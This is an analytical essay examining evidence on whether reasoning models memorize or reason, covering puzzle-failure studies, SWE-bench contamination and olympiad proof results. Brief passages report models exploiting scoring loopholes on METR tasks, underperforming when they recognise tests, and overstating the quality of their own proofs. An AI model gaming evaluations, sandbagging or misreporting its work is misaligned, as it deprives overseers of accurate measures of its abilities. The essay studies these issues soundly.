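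The collapse alone can't show whether a model is matching patterns or making occasional slips. A model that had memorized the solutions for up to seven disks would fail at eight, and so would a model that understood the puzzle but got one move in 50 wrong. Telling them apart requires looking at which mistakes the models make and when.

### Slips or borrowed patterns

R1's results on Tower of Hanoi are about what occasional mistakes on single moves would produce. Its 18.2% success rate with eight disks implies that it got 99.3% of moves right. At the same rate, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts on average, so its score of zero is unsurprising.

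Claude's results don't fit a constant, independent chance of error on each move. If its first mistake with eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50, it gets roughly one move in 50 wrong. At that rate it would solve five disks only about half the time, but it solved them almost every time. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. The errors could still be slips, since more disks are harder to keep track of.

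More strangely, the models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though they got past move 100 with ten. Under the recursive procedure, the first 1,023 moves for 12 disks are identical to the complete solution for ten, so a model following it should do equally well on both up to that point. The paper reports only that this sometimes happens, and chance would produce some cases. If the pattern were systematic, it would be good evidence that the models were not simply following the procedure and making mistakes.

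The difference between puzzles is also evidence against a single error rate. Claude wrote 31 correct moves for a five-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around the fourth crossing in a river puzzle with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. This explanation would favor the memorization side, but nobody has measured how often either puzzle appears in the training data. Lawsen's simpler explanation is that each move in Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while other puzzles require a search.

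The researchers tested one version of the slip explanation. Models choose tokens partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers turned off the randomness in R1, it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky token choices are not the cause. But the test does not rule out other slips, because a model that has lost track of where a disk is will make a wrong move even without randomness.

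#### Tests with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). The models Apple tested followed the right plan for dozens of moves before going wrong, so Sinha and colleagues think the models failed at execution. To study execution alone, they gave models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

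Most models got the first step right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the open models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model saw, the more new ones it made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Mistakes therefore aren't independent, and the reason is itself a kind of pattern-matching. A model that has learned to continue text in keeping with what came before will follow mistakes with more mistakes.

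This finding doesn't fully explain Apple's results, because recent reasoning models hardly showed the effect. They could also execute far longer tasks in a single turn. R1 managed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, but success at adding up numbers doesn't guarantee success at the puzzle.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the slip explanation most closely, again using Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The researchers labeled the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that determines which disk moves from the move's number alone. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They then asked for longer and longer stretches of the solution. Accuracy fell as their model of accumulating small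 random errors predicts, and they conclude that reasoning had not failed.

Other causes could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove the explanation. But the result makes Apple's experiment with the supplied recipe look less damaging. A model following Apple's recursive recipe has to remember where it is in a nest of smaller towers, which the binary rule doesn't require, and it might fail because it forgets.

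#### One move at a time

Su and colleagues had the standard versions of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time, which should help if slips are the whole problem. Their program blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Any legal position in Tower of Hanoi can still lead to the goal, so the models could recover from any single mistake. But they failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once.

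The models failed by returning to positions they had already reached. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position continued exactly as it had before about 40% of the time, although it had the full history of its moves. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices moved further from both the best moves and random ones, which suggests fixed habits. In the study by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro taking turns also often moved back and forth without making progress, though they rarely broke a rule. They started to struggle at four disks.

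These loops are the best evidence for pattern-matching in any of the puzzle studies, because slips can't explain why a model keeps choosing the same useless moves. The evidence is still thin, since Su and colleagues ran each test once and used no reasoning models in the step-by-step version.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a different system, which solved the 20-disk puzzle, a task of more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to a model handles a single step. The system repeats the call until one answer has enough more votes than the others, and it discards replies that look unreliable. The models' accuracy on single moves was evidently high enough for voting to remove the remaining errors. But people had already cut the task into steps, so the result doesn't show that a model could organize a long solution by itself.

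Slips and borrowed patterns can also occur in the same answer. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempting the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without a thinking mode. It makes 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and continues with invalid moves until move 63, where it writes that all the disks are in place. Seven disks need 127 moves, but six need exactly 63, so the model may have taken its stopping point from the six-disk solution.

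### Early fixation on wrong answers

The First Key Update adds that transcripts of models' intermediate steps reveal "inefficiencies such as early fixation on wrong answers". It cites no separate source for this, but the source is almost certainly *The Illusion of Thinking*, because it describes the same behavior in nearly the same words.

Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its chain of thought, checked each one with a program, and recorded how far into the chain it appeared. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then considered wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong answers first and found the right one later. On hard puzzles, it never found the right answer and often stayed with an early wrong one for the rest of the chain.

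Claude certainly wastes effort on easy puzzles. In one example with two disks, it finds the three-move solution immediately and then repeats it six more times, partly because its reasoning raises the possibility of a typo in the question. But the method probably exaggerates how much Claude's answers get worse as it thinks, because the researchers counted each distinct solution only once, where it first appeared. If Claude finds the right answer and repeats it six times, only the first counts, while any new wrong answer after that counts in the later part of the chain. A repeated wrong answer also counts only where it first appears, closer to the beginning.

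The transcripts also contain mistakes unrelated to length. In a river puzzle with two pairs, Claude rejects several positions for breaking a rule that they don't break. It then settles on a plan whose third crossing puts the first actor with the second agent while the first agent is on the other bank, which does break the rules. Claude declares the plan correct and says that nobody was ever left with the wrong agent. A small error rate can't explain this, because the plan has only five crossings and Claude repeatedly misapplied the main rule.

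### Right answers from wrong steps

Apple's puzzles make it difficult to get the right answer through faulty reasoning, because the answer is the list of steps. Most benchmarks check only a final number, so a model can get full marks with a faulty argument. The First Key Update cites two papers for the claim that models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic.

*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moell, 2025) tested eight models on 50 new word problems at high-school level, with both the answers and the solution steps checked by hand. Newer models such as o3-mini and R1 got more answers right, but every model made errors in spatial reasoning, planning and arithmetic, and some correct answers rested on faulty steps. Common faults included unwarranted assumptions and too much reliance on patterns in the numbers. Because the problems were new, the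 models can't have recalled the answers from a leaked copy, so the faulty steps behind correct answers point to shortcuts or to errors that happened to lead to the right result.

The other is *Thinking Machines* (2025), by Asperti, Naibo and Coen, which the First Key Update cites for the same sentence.

Fifty problems are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often it happens in general. Readers can't detect it from a benchmark score or from what models claim about their own work. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), models nearly always claimed to have solved olympiad problems, even when their proofs contained unjustified steps.

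### Whether the written steps produce the answer

When a model gives a correct answer with a flawed solution, it may have followed the flawed steps and been lucky, or it may have reached the answer in some other way and written a poor account of it. Someone who marks the solution by hand can't tell which. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

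Chains may not always be faithful. Shojaee and colleagues mention a discrepancy between models' thoughts and their final answers, and cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Their own two-disk example is a mild case of a chain contributing little to the answer, because Claude had the answer before it wrote most of the text. Doubts about faithfulness also make the fixation result harder to interpret, because a program can establish which solutions Claude wrote down and in what order, but not whether Claude was still considering them.

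In long tasks, though, the written steps do help models reach the answer. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps of their addition task without writing anything down, while R1, which writes out its reasoning, completed more than 100. R1 was also trained differently, which may account for some of the difference. But so large a gap would be hard to explain if the chain of thought had no effect on the result.

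A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the model's later answers change too. Sinha and colleagues did this by planting mistakes in models' earlier answers. Standard models then made more mistakes of their own, so the earlier answers did affect the later ones. Recent reasoning models were mostly unaffected by the planted mistakes, which makes them more reliable on long tasks. But the researchers altered the models' earlier answers, not their chains of thought, so the test doesn't show how far a reasoning model depends on the steps it has just written. Researchers could test that by changing a step in the middle of a chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

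## Leaked questions, memorized answers and scoring loopholes

A model can also do well on a test because it saw the questions, or something close to them, during training. Bengio and colleagues warn in both the First Key Update and the 2026 report that this inflates benchmark scores. In the Key Update, they also say that models memorized questions from SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming ability. The study they rely on found signs of memorization, but mostly of program code rather than questions, and it didn't measure how much this raises scores.

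### How much a leak can add

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model solves 90% of the leaked questions and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 69%. If it would have solved 60% of the leaked questions anyway, the leak adds nine points. The gain is always the leaked share multiplied by how much the leak raises the success rate on those questions.

The leaked share alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a leak inflates a score. If the model could solve 85% of the questions without the leak, the same leak would add only 1.5 points. But on a very hard test, where the model would otherwise score 5%, the leak would raise its score to 30.5%. Leaks inflate scores most on the hardest tests, which are also the ones people cite as evidence of reasoning.

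In practice, nobody knows how often the model would have answered the leaked questions correctly without the leak. Questions that appear all over the web are often classics with many published explanations, so a model might do better on them even if it had never seen their exact wording. Comparing scores on the leaked questions with scores on the rest could therefore exaggerate the effect of the leak.

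In *Evaluation Data Contamination in LLMs*, Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2024) judge each method of detecting contamination by whether models do better on the questions it flags. Across 13 benchmarks and seven models, they found that contamination may matter much more than developers had reported, and that how much a model benefits depends on its size.

### Three ways to look for leaks

The most direct method is to search the training data for text from the test, usually for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. One sentence of the baker problem reads "She fills 7 boxes and has 5 rolls left over", which contains six runs of five words. The older worksheet had 6 boxes and 4 leftover rolls. If its sentence is otherwise identical, none of the six runs match, because each contains a number that changed. The search would miss the worksheet, even though the worksheet shows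 how to solve the problem. A search for runs of three words would find "rolls left over", but it would also flag unrelated text that used the phrase, such as a bakery blog.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they often show the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen it before. Reproducing a short, predictable passage is much weaker evidence. A model that fails may still have seen the item, and might remember enough to help it choose an answer even if it can't recite the text. Testers can also measure how probable the model rates the test's exact wording, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that this requires probabilities that most models available only through a company's online service don't provide.

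The third method compares scores on the test with scores on new questions of the same kind. It doesn't require access to the training data or a model that can recite anything from memory, but the new questions have to be as hard as the originals. The same issue arose with Apple's altered arithmetic problems.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A model gets the bug report, called an "issue", and the project's code from before the fix. It has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The Key Update uses the benchmark to illustrate progress, reporting that the best models went from solving about 40% of the problems in late 2024 to over 60% in 2025. But the projects are public, so the bug reports, discussions and fixes are all on the web.

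In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs that models remember this material. In their first experiment, they gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 named a correct file 76% of the time.

A programmer who knew the project well could often do the same. Someone who has worked on a plotting library for years knows roughly where it keeps the code for axis labels. Models also learn the layout of popular projects from their training data, and this is useful knowledge rather than cheating. The test therefore depends on comparisons with other issues. Liang and colleagues used 200 problems from the original SWE-bench that are not in the Verified set, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 issues from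 seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch.

The averages in this table are calculated from the scores in their charts:

| Issues | o3 | Average of the ten models | Average when the issue names no file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

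The last column matters because 27% of the Verified issues mention a file path or an import statement that reveals the answer. Removing these issues lowers every score, but the large gap between SWE-bench issues and the others remains.

Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorization here. One is memory of individual problems, and the other is a bias toward the twelve projects in the benchmark. Their charts support the first much better than the second. If models had an advantage on those twelve projects in general, they should do better on new issues from them than on issues from other projects. On average, they do equally well on both. (The abstract puts the best score on the other projects at 53%, a figure that later papers repeat, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

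The evidence that the Verified set is special is also weak. The models do slightly better on it than on the rest of SWE-bench, which Liang and colleagues attribute to its wide use in evaluations. But people chose the Verified problems by hand, partly to remove badly described ones, and a clear bug report makes the right file easier to guess. Without the issues that name a file, the gap shrinks to less than two points. One of the two GPT-4o versions did better on the rest of SWE-bench, although the researchers write that the sets rank in the same order for all models.

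The remaining gap, 13 to 17 points between SWE-bench problems and newer issues from the same projects, is harder to explain away. Memory of the original fixes would produce it, and so would memory of how the projects organized their code a few years ago, if the projects have since moved some files. The newer issues may also be harder. Liang and colleagues checked issue length and the number of files for their main outside comparisons, but not how hard each bug was to locate.

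(They also report results for C# and for a set of code-restructuring tasks. Those scores are far lower, but one set uses another programming language, and the other gives instructions that average under 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a Verified issue.)

### What the 35% measures

In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that models showed up to 35% verbatim overlap with benchmark problems, compared with 18% on similar tasks elsewhere. They take this as a sign that the models had memorized benchmark questions during training.

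The figures come from the second experiment in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, which gave the models the issue and the relevant file, with the functions that the real fix changed cut out. The models had to write those functions from scratch, with only their names and locations as hints. The researchers calculated what share of the five-token runs in each model's output also appeared in the real, corrected code, so the 35% measures overlap with the solution.

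It is also the result for a single model, Claude 4 Opus. The eight models in this experiment scored as follows on the Verified set and on newer issues from the same projects:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer issues, same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 8.0% |
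| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Every model overlaps more with the older code, so the direction of the result is solid, but it is less clear how much of the overlap comes from memorized *answers*. Some overlap is unavoidable, because programmers follow conventions and there are only so many ways to write a loop. Liang and colleagues call text overlap a noisy indicator for complex fixes, since any working solution will share some text with the official one. The 18% for Claude 4 Opus on newer issues gives a rough idea of how much overlap to expect without a leaked answer. It isn't a clean baseline, because the researchers chose issues from after the benchmark's cutoff date, and the models' training data may extend past that date.

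Another complication is that most fixes are small. If a fix changes one line of a 20-line function, the other 19 lines were in the project before anybody reported the bug. A model that had memorized the old, faulty version would score very high on overlap even though it had not memorized the fix.

Liang and colleagues checked for this by also measuring overlap with the faulty version. On the Verified set, the Claude models' output was only about two to six percentage points closer to the corrected code than to the faulty code. For OpenAI's models, the difference was generally under two points. Most of the 35% is therefore overlap with code that the two versions share. The models may still have memorized the fixes, because a one-line change can't much affect the overlap of a whole function, even if the model reproduces it perfectly.

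On the newer issues, six of the eight models were closer to the *faulty* code. That reversal is probably the study's best evidence that models memorized particular fixes, because they lean toward the corrected code only where it could have been in their training data. But they could have learned it without training on the benchmark, since once a project accepts a fix, every later copy of the library includes the corrected code.

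The Key Update's sentence therefore needs several corrections. The 35% overlap was for one model, not models in general. The overlap was with solutions rather than questions, and mostly with code that existed before the fix. The researchers make the milder claim that gains on the benchmark "may be partially driven by memorization".

The experiment provides even less evidence about reasoning models, the subject of the debate. Because of cost, Liang and colleagues included only one of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini, and its overlap was the lowest of all. If the gains from reasoning training came from reciting code, one would expect o3-mini to recite more than GPT-4o, but it recited only a quarter as much. However, o3-mini is a small model, and small models generally memorize less.

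### Finishing the code, and what that adds to the score

In the third experiment, the models were given only the lines just before a change in the real fix, without the bug report, and had to write what came next. Liang and colleagues counted a problem as compromised if a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised problems ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

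Reproducing a fix without knowing what the bug is suggests recall, but the 31.6% probably includes some correct guesses too. A changed passage can be as short as one line, and some lines are easy to predict from the ones above. The other two experiments had comparison sets to show how often models would succeed by guessing, but this one had none.

None of the three experiments measures how much memory raises a model's score on the actual benchmark, but a calculation based on the leaks gives a rough limit. Liang and colleagues put the score of Claude 4 Opus, with tools, at over 70%. If it solved every one of the compromised problems, and only because it remembered them, it must still have solved 56% of the others to reach 70% overall. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude might have solved many of the compromised problems anyway, or larger, if it half-remembers other fixes that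 it can't recite. A simple further test would be to compare a model's success on the problems it can recite with its success on equally difficult ones that it can't.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more careful way to test recall. Human experts break each bug report into pieces, from general to specific, and show them to the model a few at a time. The model starts with the problem's identification number and a small part of the report, and never sees the project's files, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts check its answer for details of the real problem that they haven't yet revealed. Such details are better evidence of recall than a correct file name, because the experts can ask for something more specific whenever a lucky guess seems possible. The method still relies on the experts' judgment of what a knowledgeable programmer could have guessed.

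Replacing the experts with AI models would make such checks cheaper, but the models may not judge independently. In a pilot for *Cross-Context Verification*, models that could see earlier models' conclusions tended to confirm them, which eliminated the benefit of a second check.

### Tests that fail correct answers

On 23 February 2026, 20 days after the second full report came out, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also reviewed 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not reliably solve. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, 59.4% of these failures were due to flawed tests rather than the model's limitations.

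That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If their tests reject every correct solution except the official one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the official fixes would score about 84%. A model that remembered them could score higher. At the top of the scale, scores may therefore reflect memory more than skill, and a rise from 80% to 90% would be weak evidence of better programming. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests are one reason a model struggles.

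Faulty tests can also inflate a model's score. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reviews earlier studies of whether accepted solutions work. One study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified found that a flaw in the benchmark's validation let wrong solutions pass, and that these made up an average of 7.8% of the solutions that passed. At that rate, a model that scored 70% would have correctly solved only 64.5% of the tasks.

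In an older study, Aleithan and colleagues manually checked 251 solutions that a GPT-4-based system had produced for the original SWE-bench. In 32.67% of cases the issue already contained the complete solution, and 12.75% of the solutions were wrong but passed the tests. A solution leaked in the issue differs from a memorized one because the model can read it in the question. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is for. People who report real bugs often suggest a fix, and a good programmer uses it, but copying the suggestion shows very little about reasoning.

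The audit came too late to be included in the 2026 report, in which Bengio and colleagues chart SWE-bench Verified scores up to November 2025 as one of four measures of progress.

### Five references on contamination

The 2026 report has a short passage on contamination. Bengio and colleagues write that most developers neither track nor disclose it, and that it can inflate scores so that they reflect a model's "capacity to memorise answers" instead of its true ability. They cite five papers for this, which do rather different jobs:

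- *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* supports the statement about disclosure.
- *The Leaderboard Illusion* supports the statement about inflated scores, but it is mainly about a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. That inflates a ranking without any leaked answers.
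- *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compares scores on a well-known benchmark with scores on newly written equivalents.
- *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-Training Language Models* is an experiment in which researchers trained small models from scratch, with and without test material in the training data.
- *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* is a larger experiment of the same type on machine translation.

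Bengio and colleagues cite the last three for memorized answers in particular. The two training experiments are good evidence that leaks can inflate scores, because the researchers controlled what the models saw. Neither can show how much of a leading reasoning model's score comes from leaks. Translation is also less relevant to the dispute, because a model gains from reproducing the wording of a memorized reference translation, whereas it can reach the answer to a mathematics problem without having seen it. Only the arithmetic paper tests for score inflation from leaks in models that people use, and it found little sign of it in the most capable ones.

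The sentence in the 2026 report is accurate because it claims only that contamination can have this effect. The references don't support reading it as an estimate of how contamination affects the leading models' scores.

### Which documents an answer depends on

Evidence also suggests that models don't usually answer reasoning questions by looking up the answers in memory. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents most influenced a model's answers. Their method approximates how an answer would change if a document had counted for more or less in training. They applied it to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training data.

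For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and each question depended on a mostly different set of documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often showed how to do that kind of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code.

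In terms of the baker problem, the models did not behave like the model that recites the worksheet. The study has more trouble telling the other possibilities apart, because a document that explains equal groups and remainders would influence every problem of that type, whether the model understood the method or only put new numbers into a familiar solution.

The sample covered a small part of the training data, so the answers to the mathematical problems may have been in the rest. But the sample did contain answers to many of the factual questions, which makes the contrast fairly convincing. The bigger limitation is that the problems were easy and the models had no modern reasoning training. The result may not apply to olympiad problems, or to a famous benchmark that appears many times on the web.

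None of the five papers cited in the 2026 report's passage on contamination is a study of this type. Including one would have been useful, because readers learn from the passage that models can memorize answers, but not that researchers who looked for the sources of reasoning answers mostly found explanations of how to solve such problems.

### Credit for something other than the task

A model can also score highly on questions it has never seen if the scoring has a loophole. Unlike a leak, a loophole can't be prevented by keeping the questions secret. Reasoning training may make the problem worse because it reinforces whatever passes the automatic check, including answers that exploit a loophole the model found by chance.

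Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. They conclude from both that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They mention elsewhere that shortcuts on multiple-choice tests inflate scores, but in their summary of recent developments they treat loopholes as a safety problem and don't connect them with the rising scores.

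Recognizing a test and exploiting a loophole can push scores in opposite directions. A model that recognizes a test may hold back, which makes it look weaker than it is. The First Key Update refers to demonstrations of models underperforming when researchers assess them. Loopholes make a model look better at the intended task, but they can also hide abilities, because researchers don't see whether the model could have done the task without the loophole.

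The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

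The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of seven months for a similar measure. At that pace, the difference between scoring rules equals more than two and a half years of progress. Even with a doubling every four months, it would equal a year and a half.

Part of the spread comes from how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR has few very long tasks, so rescoring a handful of them can push that length far beyond any task it has tested. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would be a mistake to take 71 or 270 hours literally.

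No scoring rule removes the uncertainty. If METR counts an attempt with cheating as a failure, it may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. If it counts the attempt as a success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. If it leaves the attempt out, it assumes the model would have done about as well on that task as on the others, which is doubtful if the model cheats mostly when a task is too hard. METR can find out whether the model can do the task honestly by closing the loophole and running the task again.

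Cheating of this kind is weak evidence that models only memorize. A model that finds an unintended way to pass an unfamiliar task has worked something out, even though it did not do what the score is meant to measure. It would be wrong to attribute the difference between 270 and 11.3 hours to recall, or to read the 270 hours as skill at long programming projects.

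## Scores on problems that were new to the models

A model can't recall the answer to a problem that nobody had published when its training ended, so scores on new problems are the best evidence against plain recall. Bengio and colleagues use several such scores as signs of rapid progress. But in the 2026 report, they also list solving "maths and science problems that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the tasks that most experts agree general-purpose AI cannot perform.

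This entry has no reference, and its term "novel insight" is not defined. By May 2026, general-purpose models had earned over 95% of the points on an olympiad that asks for full proofs. The entry is therefore out of date if an insight only has to be new to the solver. If it has to be new to everyone, olympiads can't test it, because the people who set the problems already know the solutions.

### What a new problem rules out

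To test models on new problems, researchers can write problems after a model's training has ended, keep problems unpublished, or use open problems, which nobody has solved. But a recent problem is new only to models trained before it was published, since the training data of later models may include the solutions. Outsiders usually can't check who has seen an unpublished problem. And a problem listed as open may have a solution that few people know about. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about.

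Even a new problem may resemble old ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a programming contest. Given a long string of zeros and ones and a shorter one, the task is to find the smallest number of digits to flip in the shorter string so that it appears somewhere in the longer one. Comparing the two at every position takes too long when the strings can have up to a million digits. The trick is to rewrite the number of mismatches as a convolution, a kind of sliding sum, which a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can calculate for all positions at once.

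The researchers call such problems knowledge-heavy because the difficulty lies mostly in knowing the technique. A model could solve this one on the day it came out, since code for the algorithm is widely available online. That would be closer to putting new numbers into an old solution than to having a new idea, though the model would not be recalling an answer.

### From failed proofs to near-perfect ones

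*Proof or Bluff?* tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. Contestants must write full proofs, so a correct final answer isn't enough. Each model attempted every problem four times. Each of the four judges had competed for their country at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven, using a marking scheme written in advance.

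DeepSeek's updated R1 scored highest, with 12.6 of 42 points (30%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models all scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

The judges marked the four leading models after the first round of grading, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous. Three of the four also came out after the olympiad and may have trained on solutions from the web. But the leaders earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest, and almost none on the others. Solutions to all six were available online, so a model that was reciting them should have earned points on the hard problems too. (Easy proofs tend to be shorter and may be easier to remember, so this isn't conclusive.)

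The most common fault was flawed logic. The judges also found that most models lacked creativity and tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Some faults seem to come from training that rewards a single marked answer. In Problem 5, for example, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave 2 as its final answer.

The First Key Update cites this study only for the point that mathematics benchmarks favor problems with clear answers and established methods, and omits its scores. It does report that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six IMO problems under competition-like conditions. Five full solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83%. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medalists grade its model's work, so OpenAI's result depends more on trusting the company.

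The editions also describe the systems that did this differently. The First Key Update calls them "general-purpose AI models". The 2026 report describes them as systems "specialised for mathematical problem-solving", and describes OpenAI's as experimental and unreleased. The difference matters because the 2026 report's entry on "novel insight" is about what *general-purpose* AI can't do.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports newer results from MathArena, a testing platform whose team overlaps with that of *Proof or Bluff?*. For the December 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, the team submitted solutions from systems available at the time. The official jury graded them, knowing that a machine had written them. A DeepSeek model, run inside additional proof-writing software, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. This is the cleanest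 of the olympiad results because the problems were new, the solutions were full proofs and the judges were independent of DeepSeek.

| Contest | System | Share of points | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | Outside experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 83% | IMO coordinators (Google DeepMind); former medalists (OpenAI) |
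| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with proof-writing software | 86% | The official jury |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | AI judges, then outside experts |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored even higher on the 2026 USAMO, at 98%. But OpenAI published the model's system card in April, a month after the contest, so the contest's date doesn't rule out that the model had seen solutions. Scores also varied a lot between companies, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview earning 74% of the points and Claude Opus 4.6 earning 47%. Because the contest has only six problems, the MathArena researchers don't consider it a reliable way to rank models, but they do think it shows overall progress.

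How much the models improved depends on which earlier score is used as the starting point. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best model released before the 2025 contest at just under 5%, which matches the scores of the original R1 and Grok 3. *Proof or Bluff?* counts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, as available before the problems became public. From either starting point, models went from failing most of the problems to solving nearly all of them within a year.

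The 2026 grades needed a human check because models can overgrade their own proofs. In 2025, the judges gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still gave its own proofs 59% of the points, 12 percentage points more than the experts did, though GPT-5.4's grades were much closer to the experts'. Proof scores are therefore much weaker evidence when a company has them graded only by its own model than when they come from these contests.

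### Programming problems that need an observation

The First Key Update reports that the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems in LiveCodeBench Pro and none of the hard ones without external tools. The more obvious explanation for the failure is that the hard problems are extremely hard, rather than that the model had no leaked answers to rely on. A reader could easily conclude the latter, which would seem to support the skeptics, because the update gives the result straight after the evidence that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified and introduces it with "Similarly".

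Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from leading contests, saving each one before solutions or discussions appeared online. They sorted the problems by Elo rating. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones up to 3000, and hard ones above that. More than 99.9% of participants can't solve the hard problems, and even the strongest competitors fail to solve some of them during the contest. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored zero on the hard problems, but its overall rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants.

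By the usual Elo formula, a person rated 2116 has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, so a score of zero on such problems would be unremarkable. But if the medium problems are spread evenly across their difficulty range, the same person would solve only about a fifth of them, while o4-mini-high solved more than half. The model also failed 17% of the easy problems, most of which such a person would solve. Its results don't track difficulty the way a person's would, and its drop to zero is sharper than its medium score would suggest.

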